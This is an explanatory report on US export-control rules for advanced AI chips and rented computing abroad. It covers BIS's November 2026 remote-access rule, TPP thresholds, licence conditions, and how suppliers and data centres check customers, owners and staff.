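# Customer checks and employee screening as conditions for access to advanced AI chips and computing abroad

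## How advanced AI chips and computing power reach users abroad

A government that lets a data centre abroad have advanced AI chips may require customer checks and employee screening, among other conditions. These chips are processors that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running a large AI model. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the best known. A data centre holds them in servers, often by the thousand, and its operator either uses the computing power or rents it out over the internet. The United States limits where the chips may go and who may use them. A company that sells or runs them abroad must therefore carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customers are, who owns or controls them, and what they will do with the product. Some US schemes have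 also required the operator to screen employees with access to the machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these limits into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and enforces them. It introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. A year later, it restated its reasons, saying that the chips help to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them for AI models that would help it surpass the United States and its allies militarily (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

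A restricted country, for this purpose, is Macau or any country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 rule also covers companies located elsewhere if their headquarters, or those of their ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), are in a restricted country, so a firm with its offices and staff in Singapore can count as Chinese for chip exports.

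### The path of one server

A server with eight H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre starts with a chip design from Nvidia, which has no factory of its own. A foundry, in this case TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon, and the foundry or a specialist packaging firm encloses and tests it. These manufacturers hold the hardware, but the only customer they know is the designer who placed the order. That is enough with a client like Nvidia, but an unfamiliar design house might be ordering on behalf of somebody in China. BIS set out extra checks for foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

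The finished chips go to a server maker, which builds them into a machine with memory, networking and cooling. It may sell the machine directly to one of the big cloud companies, whose names and sites are well known in the industry. Smaller buyers tend to go through a distributor, which makes them harder for companies further up the supply chain to identify. The distributor has the server in its warehouse, an invoice and a delivery address, but the server maker may have only the distributor's word for who is buying. Nvidia is one step further from the buyer than the server maker, and a second distributor would add another step.

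A server in Malaysia may well belong to a tenant of the data centre rather than to the data centre's owner. Many data-centre owners rent out floor space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. These landlords know their tenants but cannot see what runs on the machines. According to a 2026 advisory on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, they may be liable for restricted chips or forbidden users that come in through a tenant or subtenant. The advisory recommends that they stop assuming, as they may have done, that export controls are of little concern to them.

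The tenant here is a cloud operator, which owns the server, controls the log-ins and sells computing power by the hour. It sells some of that power directly to users and some to a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and sells it in smaller lots. The reseller knows who its users are, but the operator may know only the reseller. The user may also be working for someone else. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), points out that BIS now expects suppliers to consider whether a customer from an unrestricted country is renting computing power to train a model for a Chinese company.

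The companies that handle the chip first know least about who will use it, and the reseller, who may know the user best, never handles a chip, so no single party can do the whole check. BIS has responded by putting duties on several of them. Its rule on remote access, in effect since 19 November 2026, binds the suppliers of the hardware and whoever holds it afterwards, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In practice, each party has to ask the next one down the chain what it knows about the party after that, and decide how far to believe the answer.

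### Chips moved, computing power rented, secrets taken

The checks are meant to prevent three different losses, and a check that works well against one can be useless against another.

The most straightforward way to lose control of chips is diversion, in which someone moves them to a place, person or use that the rules do not allow. For example, a server in a Malaysian warehouse might be moved to Shenzhen. The useful questions concern physical facts, such as whether the buyer exists, whether it has a building with enough electricity and cooling to run what it has ordered, and whether the machines are still there a year later. A paper check at the time of sale can establish that the buyer exists, but confirming that the machines are still in place requires some way of accounting for hardware after delivery.

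A restricted company can use advanced chips without moving them, by opening a cloud account, or having someone open one for it, and using chips in Malaysia from an office in China. An inspector could visit the data centre, match every serial number and find nothing wrong. The cloud operator and its resellers therefore have to check who the customer is, who owns it or is acting through it, and how much computing power it is using and for what. They have to keep checking, because an account that was harmless when opened may have a new owner or a much larger workload six months later.

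Export law was slow to cover rented computing because it developed to control things that cross borders. BIS used to advise that a company selling computing capacity was outside the EAR because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale quote this advice and call the new rule a significant exception to it. Meanwhile, the rental business grew. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes companies from restricted countries renting capacity in data centres outside those countries, some of them in Southeast Asia. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. It attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, but says some of the chips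 probably went on to China. Import totals don't distinguish the two, because a server shipped to Malaysia is counted the same way whether it stays there to serve a Chinese firm or is later diverted to China.

Quantity matters more for renting than for smuggling, because a few hours on a few chips is not enough to train a large model. The EAR measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 peaks at roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 16,000 (2,000 × 8). On sixteen-bit numbers it performs about half as many operations, so its TPP is about the same (1,000 × 16). Multiplying by bit length therefore prevents a maker from lowering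 a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different number format. The eight-chip server in Malaysia has a total TPP of about 128,000. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 H100s.

TPP measures a chip's capacity, so an idle H100 has the same TPP as a busy one. The figure shows the most a customer could do with the chips, but not how the customer is using them.

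Insiders, meaning people with authorised access such as engineers, contractors and executives, can also steal chip designs, security details and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Someone who copies that file gets the product of months of computing without buying chips or renting computing time. Even careful customer checks will not catch this, because the thief is not a customer. The relevant checks cover employees' identities and ties before they get access, how much access their jobs require, and whether anyone would notice a large file being copied out.

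Insiders also matter for the other two losses. A warehouse manager can sign for servers that are already gone, and a sales manager can approve a shell company as a customer. One corrupt manager can make a data centre's customer checks practically useless, however good they are. This is probably the best reason to treat KYC and staff screening together, since they otherwise have little in common, including their origins. KYC comes from anti-money-laundering laws, which require banks to establish who their account holders are. Insider-threat programmes come from the protection of classified work. A 2011 presidential order required US agencies to have them after an army analyst passed a huge number of secret documents to WikiLeaks.

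US export law also treats the three losses differently. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, included a specific control on model weights, but BIS never enforced the scheme. BIS removed the whole scheme, including that control, on 19 November 2026, Holland & Knight report. The rule that removed it also tightened the controls on shipping chips and on renting out their computing power.

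### What a licence is, and how far it reaches

An export licence is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient for a particular use. Many exports don't need one. When one is required, the exporter must apply for it, and the recipient must also keep the goods from being diverted, according to the advisory on Mondaq. The requirement can also cover a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change in who has the goods or how they are used within one foreign country. Under the remote-access rule, a Malaysian operator that starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold has made an in-country transfer, even if no machines have moved.

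A US agency can regulate a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Malaysian data centre because of where the technology came from. Under foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad with US technology can fall under the EAR even if it has never been in the United States. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) counts more than a dozen of these rules. A controlled chip also stays under the EAR when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026).

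General Prohibition 10 also covers people who don't think of themselves as exporters. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. A data centre can therefore break US law by buying chips it knows were smuggled, even if it buys them second-hand from a local seller for local use.

BIS may attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026 it published the terms for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the country, and the final recipient must run rigorous KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter's licence therefore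 depends on checks that a company in China carries out and that the exporter may have trouble inspecting.

### What counts as knowing

A company can commit some export offences without knowing it. If it ships controlled goods without a licence to an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies that may not receive them, it has committed a violation even if it made an honest mistake. Under the controls on end use, however, whether a sale to a Malaysian data centre needs a licence because of the centre's Chinese customers depends on whether the seller had "knowledge" of them.

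The EAR's definition of knowledge includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or will come about and "an awareness of a high probability" of it, so a seller can't safely avoid knowledge by never asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the definition in 2004 and added that such awareness can be proved by evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996. The US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same standard since 1988, chiefly against companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid learning of them, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains.

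Suppose a distributor gets an order for 200 servers from a new company in Malaysia. Nobody has mentioned China, but the buyer will not give the address where it will install the machines, and the data centre it names cannot confirm that it has the power to run them. Both facts are among the red flags that BIS published in May 2025. A red flag obliges the seller to inquire further before going ahead. Each may have an innocent explanation, but if the distributor ships without looking for one, BIS can argue that the distributor was aware of a high probability of diversion and chose not to find out. The definition gives no percentage for "high", so how much inquiry is enough remains a matter of judgement.

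BIS has begun to bring cases based on what an exporter had "reason to know". In July 2025 one exporter accepted a $140 million penalty for such violations, in what Morgan Lewis describes as the first settlement of its kind. The firm warns data centres against relying on standard contract clauses and self-certifications, since a customer's signature does not outweigh other evidence that something is wrong. The seller's best protection is a record of what it asked, what answers it got and why it believed them. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also expected exporters to obtain and keep information on the checks that foreign data centres make on their own customers.

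## Which rules require the checks, and of whom

A company that sells, installs or rents out advanced AI chips abroad can find the US rules that bind it by asking four questions in order: where the chips are going, where the recipient and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, who will use the computing power, and how much they will use. Any of the answers can make a licence necessary. For example, the supplier of a data centre in Germany may need a licence if a Chinese company owns the centre or rents a large part of it, even though Germany raises no concern as a destination.

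As of early December 2026, most of the answers come from the remote-access rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may then change it. The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on the government's vocabulary. The new term does not indicate how capable a system is.

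The rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of such chips, when sold separately. Under the EAR's usual "de minimis" provisions, a foreign-made product with only a small share of American content is not controlled. Morrison Foerster explains that a company can't use those provisions here if it knows that the product will eventually be put to a forbidden use.

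### Where the chips are going

Destination is the easiest thing to check. The EAR already required a licence to send advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries listed over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. (Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, but BIS's own summary lists only the five.) The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, so a supplier must apply even to send a Malaysian university one server for weather forecasting.

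BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case. It considers US security and foreign policy, how well the country runs its own export controls, and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. BIS could therefore refuse an operator in Thailand that has faultless customer checks if the Thai government falls short on export controls or enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026).

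American companies get easier terms in the five countries. The supplier needs no licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the products. BIS posts filing instructions, which it warns may change, on its page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. A supplier can hardly complete such a report without checking its customer, so the exclusion replaces the licence with a lighter form of KYC. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage, because a Malaysian competitor building nearby has to wait for a licence.

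The exclusion covers only where the chips are sent. WilmerHale points out that the rule's separate control on remote access has no exception for US-run data centres. An American operator in Johor can get its chips if it files a monthly report, but it must still ask who its large customers are.

### Who owns the recipient

The licence requirement for companies based in restricted countries, or with owners there, dates from November 2023. BIS repeated it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS had reason to repeat it, because it had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters were unsure which related controls still applied.

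The 2023 requirement covers chips exported "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters or parent. In the preamble to the remote-access rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company if that company buys it, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's capacity. "Primary" means more than 50 percent of the total computing power. Many companies took "for an entity" more narrowly, to mean chips delivered to such an entity.

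This matters most for small sites, because the test is a share of capacity and has no minimum size. Suppose a data centre in Germany rents all 200 of its H100 chips to one Chinese company. Their combined TPP of about 3.2 million is far below the 12 million at which the new remote-access control begins, but on BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement, the supplier needed a licence anyway. Steptoe think this may cast doubt on "bare-metal" rentals of whole physical machines to Chinese customers. An operator therefore has to work out both how much capacity each restricted customer uses and what share of the total that is.

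### Who uses the computing power, and how much

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending covered chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with a restricted headquarters or ultimate parent. Access through an intermediary counts. BIS reviews applications case by case. The EAR's licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying, are unavailable unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence, regardless of what the company knew.

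Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 128,000, so 93 servers come to 11.9 million and 94 come to just over 12 million. A customer that rents 94 servers for a week has access to the same TPP as one that rents them for a year. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

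BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer over several of them. Linked data centers are separate sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer has 60 servers in Johor and 60 in Jakarta, each site provides about 7.7 million TPP. If the sites are linked, their combined 15.4 million puts the operator over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

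The definition leaves a gap because the threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group of them, not to the customer's total. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without putting any of them over 12 million. It would struggle to train one large model on all 7,000 chips, because the ten operators' machines would have no fast connection between them, but it could run finished models or train smaller ones.

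Because of the words "to or for", suppliers must consider whom a customer is training models for. BIS's explanation, which Holland & Knight quote, also covers a customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". That wording is very broad. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners might rent 1,000 H100s, train a model for its own business and later license it to a firm in Shanghai. The cloud operator may need a licence once it has reason to know about the deal. Few operators would ordinarily know, and to find out they would have to ask about their customers' customers, which is much more intrusive than checking a company's registration.

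### What the supplier must find out

Under a note to section 744.24, the information the supplier gets about the data centre's own checks must include whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. The supplier does not have to interview those customers itself. It must also tell the recipient that it has to follow the EAR's KYC guidance and needs BIS's permission for any later change to a forbidden use.

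This duty covers more than the licence requirement does. Whether a customer is restricted depends on its headquarters and its ultimate parent, but the supplier must gather information about ownership or control more generally. A Korean company with a minority investor in Beijing may well be unrestricted, but the supplier must still collect information about the investor. Holland & Knight suspects that BIS is stretching "ultimate parent" to include control without ownership. If so, a customer could be restricted because of who appoints its directors or runs its business, even if none of its shareholders is in a restricted country.

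The law firms describe differently what happens when a data centre can't or won't give enough information. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter would then need a licence. The account in the National Law Review treats the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding, while Steptoe describe a red flag that imputes knowledge to the exporter. The difference matters when a data centre has an honest reason for refusing, such as a privacy law or a confidentiality clause. An exporter might resolve a red flag by other means, perhaps with an outside auditor's report, but would have less room to do so under a presumption of knowledge. A careful exporter will probably assume the stricter reading, since nobody has yet tested either in a published case.

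The same control applies to data centres. According to Steptoe, an operator that cannot get information from its own customers is in the same position as an exporter that cannot get it from the operator. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis had already written that data centres were expected to offer due diligence in exchange for controlled hardware. The November rule made much of that expectation a written duty.

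BIS also tightened the checks at the manufacturing end of the supply chain. It presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry or packaging firm can show otherwise. The new rule removes two of the ways of showing this when the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five added countries. In those cases the designer must generally have "approved" or "authorized" status. Foundries therefore have to screen their clients again by location and parent company. Holland & Knight warn that the rule also covers some friendly countries. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

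### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS made an exception to the remote-access control. A data centre may provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power if they use it only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat as training advanced models.

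The exception is narrowly worded. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the company relying on the exception must file a report with BIS. WilmerHale notes that a system that generates new content does not qualify. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to rank its listings, but not if the system also wrote the product descriptions. The same chips can do both jobs, so the exception depends on someone being able to tell what the customer is running.

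Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must have the licence by then, not merely have applied for it, so they depend on how fast BIS works. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale criticise the drafting because BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline. BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. A separate provision lets some shipments already on their way on 19 November proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

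### Licences for China itself

BIS usually refuses to license the most powerful chips for China, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered some less powerful ones case by case. Before *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this change, BIS applied a presumption of denial, so an applicant could expect a refusal unless it made an exceptional case. The United States raised tariffs in parallel on chips at the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

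To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its working memory, and it often limits how fast a model can run. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, well under the first limit. Steptoe reports that the case-by-case policy remained in place after the November rule, and that BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips going to China.

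The Federal Register sets out other conditions besides the sales cap and laboratory inspection. The exporter must show that the order will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The final recipient's KYC procedures must keep out certain remote users, including any that the EAR's end-user controls prohibit.

Operators of licensed data centres in China probably have the hardest KYC duty in any of the current rules. They have to tell permitted Chinese companies from prohibited ones, including any prohibited company that opens an account through a permitted affiliate. An operator in Malaysia can start by asking whether a customer is Chinese, but that doesn't narrow the search in China, where almost every customer is. Operators in China also have to screen customers on behalf of a foreign government, possibly against the wishes of their own.

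### A proposal for American cloud companies

The remote-access rule covers chips that leave the United States or are already abroad. On its face, it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre in Virginia. An earlier proposal would at least have required the operator to establish who the customer was.

It began with an executive order of January 2021. According to LexBlog, the order told the Commerce Department to impose identification and record-keeping duties on US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out servers on which customers run their own software. It was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who used American servers. The department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024 (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*).

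Under the draft, each provider would need a written customer identification programme setting out how it collects, verifies and stores customer information. It would have to work out which customers were foreign, make sure its foreign resellers had a programme too, and give the department the details, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. Providers would also have to verify a customer's beneficial owners. The draft defined these as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own or control at least 25 percent of it, according to the National Law Review.

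The 2024 proposed rule binds nobody until the department issues a final version, which it does not appear to have done. Some providers may already identify their customers this way, for commercial reasons or to comply with other laws.

### The schemes that BIS repealed

For two years BIS tried to treat some foreign data centres as trusted recipients. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme for approved foreign buyers to data centres. BIS ordinarily examines a proposed export, but under the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme it would examine the data centre in advance, and suppliers could then ship to it without a separate licence each time. The stated aim was to make exports quick and reliable. In return, the operator had to accept security conditions, including standards for its staff.

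The programme suited an operator that expected to buy chips for years, since it could go through one thorough examination and avoid repeated delays. BIS could use the programme to obtain promises about how the whole site would run. A company has less reason to reorganise its hiring or security for a licence that covers a single shipment.

The outgoing Biden administration built a much larger system on this idea, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). The most trusted group included Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Buyers there could receive chips under a licence exception, but for certain transactions they had to certify that they would not pass the chips outside the group or give outsiders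 access through cloud services. The rule thus addressed remote access nearly two years before the current measure. For orders above 253 million TPP, or roughly 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment, according to JD Supra.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. When BIS removed it, it also removed the Data Center VEU programme, although the general VEU programme remains.

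### Customer checks are now required, staff checks mostly are not

The repeal removed the clearest US requirement for a foreign data centre to vet its employees. No general rule now in force appears to replace it. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who must check customers | Staff vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for companies with a restricted headquarters or parent | In force since November 2023 | The exporter, and anyone who passes the chips on | No general duty |
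| Remote-access control, section 744.24 | In force since 19 November 2026 | The exporter and the data centre | No general duty |
| Licence for the five added countries | In force since 19 November 2026 | The exporter, which must also report sales under the exclusion for US companies | No general duty |
| Case-by-case licences for certain chips to China | In force since 15 January 2026 | The final recipient, as a condition of the exporter's licence | Not among the published conditions |
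| Customer identification for US cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never final | US providers and their foreign resellers | Not part of the main proposal |
| Data Center VEU programme | Repealed on 19 November 2026 | The approved data centre | Required |

BIS can still put conditions about staff into an individual licence, and it has many opportunities to do so because most reviews are currently case by case. One operator may therefore have a strict duty to screen its engineers while a competitor has none. These terms are usually confidential, so an outsider would have trouble telling which operators have the duty.

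The EAR also has a "deemed exports" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, so employers check nationality. But the rule covers access to technical information and does not require anyone to look into a warehouse manager's finances or past employment.

BIS now expects a data centre to know who controls its customers, but does not generally require it to know much about the employee who approves them. This imbalance is odd if insiders can defeat customer checks. One possible defence is that an operator held responsible for its customers has its own reasons to hire carefully. That argument is stronger for an honest operator with a dishonest employee than for an operator whose managers are complicit.

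### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS used to advise that it was outside the EAR. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority in the new rule than before, because the rule covers companies outside the United States that rent out chips they already have.

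The most awkward fact for BIS is that it had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access through cloud services to its powers under the 2018 law. A company challenging the rule would ask why BIS wanted this power if it already had it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

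BIS can reasonably answer that it has long controlled exports according to what the recipient will do with them. It describes the new control as a "logical extension" of that practice. The licence is for the chips, and it is needed because they will be rented out. An agency may also support a bill simply to remove doubt. The argument from use seems strongest for new shipments, because BIS is then deciding whether goods may go to a particular data centre, which is ordinary export control. It is weaker for chips already in place. When an operator in Malaysia signs a new Chinese customer, no chips move, so BIS has to treat the change of use as an in-country transfer.

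There is sharper dispute over whether the 2023 requirement applied to past deployments. BIS maintains that it always covered more than deliveries to restricted companies, and that exporters who supplied data centres mainly for a Chinese user's remote access should voluntarily disclose the violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier deployments contestable. The commentary in the National Law Review is sarcastic about the idea that companies have been breaking a prohibition since 2023 without noticing. The 2023 text did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service, and companies built data centres in Southeast Asia believing that renting was lawful.

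The claim makes it risky for some operators to apply for a licence. If Chinese companies use 30 percent of a large data centre, the operator can apply by 17 February 2027 without admitting anything about earlier years. If they use 70 percent, the application may be evidence that someone broke the 2023 rule when the chips were exported. The operator might then prefer to drop the customer quietly, which would satisfy the new rule but give BIS less information about where the chips have been used.

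The government does not seem to have been united either. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. A reluctant agency may interpret the rule narrowly or be slow to enforce it, though the disagreement does not make the rule unlawful.

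A court could eventually decide that BIS exceeded its authority, but few operators can risk acting as though it will. The penalty BIS threatens for existing services is a restriction on future exports, and its power over the export of American chips is not in serious doubt. Even an operator whose lawyers doubt BIS's reading of the statute has a strong reason to check its customers now if it expects to need the next generation of hardware.

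## Identifying a customer and its owners

Suppose a distributor receives an order for 200 servers, each with eight H100 chips, from a Spanish cloud company it has never dealt with. Shipping to Spain does not in itself require a licence, but the identity of the buyer's owners or users might mean that one is needed. If the buyer were in Malaysia, the distributor would need a licence anyway, but it would still have to identify the owners and users to complete the application. A cloud operator has to make similar checks when an unknown customer asks to rent 200 servers. If a problem emerges later, the operator can close the account, but the distributor is unlikely to recover the servers.

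### Papers and names

The distributor first has to establish that the buyer exists. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to collect a customer's full name, address, website and line of business, and to ask new customers for a copy of their business licence. A careful seller will also ask for the certificate of incorporation and the passports of the directors and of whoever signs the contract.

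Anyone with image-editing software can alter a scanned document. The distributor therefore learns most from evidence it obtains independently of the buyer, such as an extract it orders from the company register or a call to a telephone number it found on its own. These steps will expose most forgeries, but they will not expose a nominee (a person who lends their name to someone else, usually for a fee), because the nominee's passport and the company registered in their name are both genuine.

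Next, the distributor compares the names with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List, the Treasury's list of people and companies under financial sanctions, and several others. Software does the comparison, and a person decides whether each near match is real. Chinese names are particularly hard to match because they have many spellings in the Latin alphabet. One common surname is Huang in Mandarin and Wong in Cantonese, and families in Malaysia and Singapore often spell it Ng or Ooi. Searching for the name in Chinese characters and comparing dates of birth removes much of the confusion.

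Screening only the buyer's name is almost useless against a deliberate evader, who can register a company under a new name in a few days. The distributor also needs to screen directors, owners and addresses, which are harder to replace. Even then, finding no match means only that the government has not yet listed any of them.

### Owners, and people who control without owning

The distributor then traces the buyer's ownership. It gets the buyer's list of shareholders, finds the shareholders of any company on that list, and continues until it reaches individuals or a publicly traded company. It has to do this before shipping, according to an advisory on Mondaq.

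The buyer will usually supply a chart of its owners, which is a convenient starting point but shows only what the buyer chose to include. Extracts from company registers are better evidence. If the ownership chain includes a company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, where the public cannot look up a company's shareholders, the distributor depends on certified copies from the buyer or its agent to trace the chain further. The distributor can also check the annual report of a suspected parent. Accounting rules generally require a parent to include the companies it controls in its group accounts, so the report may name a subsidiary whose own documents omit the parent.

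Someone can also control a company without owning any of it. Suppose a Spanish citizen owns all of a Spanish company, but a firm in Shenzhen lent it the money for its servers and can demand repayment at any time. The lender could bankrupt the company within a week, so it can probably decide who uses the servers. The Shenzhen firm would have similar control if it had the right to appoint the directors, or if its engineers ran the data centre under contract.

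Loan agreements, shareholder agreements and board minutes can prove this kind of control. Many company registers also record loans secured on a company's property. But no document can rule out a private side agreement, and a nominee will readily sign a statement that nobody else is involved. The distributor learns more from how the buyer behaves. If the Spanish owner cannot answer simple questions about the order, while a man in Shenzhen answers them promptly and the deposit comes from a third company's account, the shareholder register probably doesn't show who is in charge.

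### Adding up ownership

Ownership percentages matter most under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025 and suspended six weeks later. Before the rule, a licence requirement for a company on the Entity List did not automatically extend to its subsidiaries. The rule extends the requirement to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Federal Register, 2025). It also counts shares held by unlisted companies that are restricted because of who owns them.

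The test applies to one link at a time. Suppose a listed firm owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. A is restricted because the listed firm owns at least half of it. B is then restricted because A owns exactly half of it, which is enough, even though the listed firm's economic interest in B is only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5). In a chain of four links, each at exactly 50 percent, the company at the bottom would be restricted even though the listed firm's interest in it was only about 6 percent.

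Multiplying the stakes also misleads in the other direction. If the listed firm owned 49 percent of A and A owned all of B, the firm's interest in B would be 49 percent, well above 30, yet neither company would be restricted. The rule can be defended on the grounds that whoever holds a majority at each link can normally decide what the next company does, and that its purpose is to control who can get the goods, not who gets the profits. But it also lets an evader avoid the restriction by keeping the listed firm's stake just below the threshold.

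In the second case, one listed firm owns 30 percent of company C and another owns 25 percent. Neither holds half, but the rule adds their stakes together even if the two firms are unconnected, and the total of 55 percent is enough for it to apply. A distributor that looked only for a controlling shareholder would miss this, so it has to screen every significant shareholder and add up the stakes held by listed firms.

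The remote-access rule's licence requirement, by contrast, depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on any ownership percentage. The table compares the two tests, assuming that all the listed firms are Chinese and that A, B, C and D have their headquarters in Spain.

| Ownership | Affiliates Rule, if it were in force | Headquarters and ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
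| Listed firm owns 60% of A, and A owns 50% of B | A and B restricted | A restricted; B uncertain if someone else owns the other half |
| Listed firm owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | Neither restricted | Depends on whether the listed firm is in practice the parent |
| Two listed firms own 30% and 25% of C | C restricted | C probably unrestricted, unless one of them controls it |
| A Chinese company on no list owns all of D | D not restricted | D restricted |

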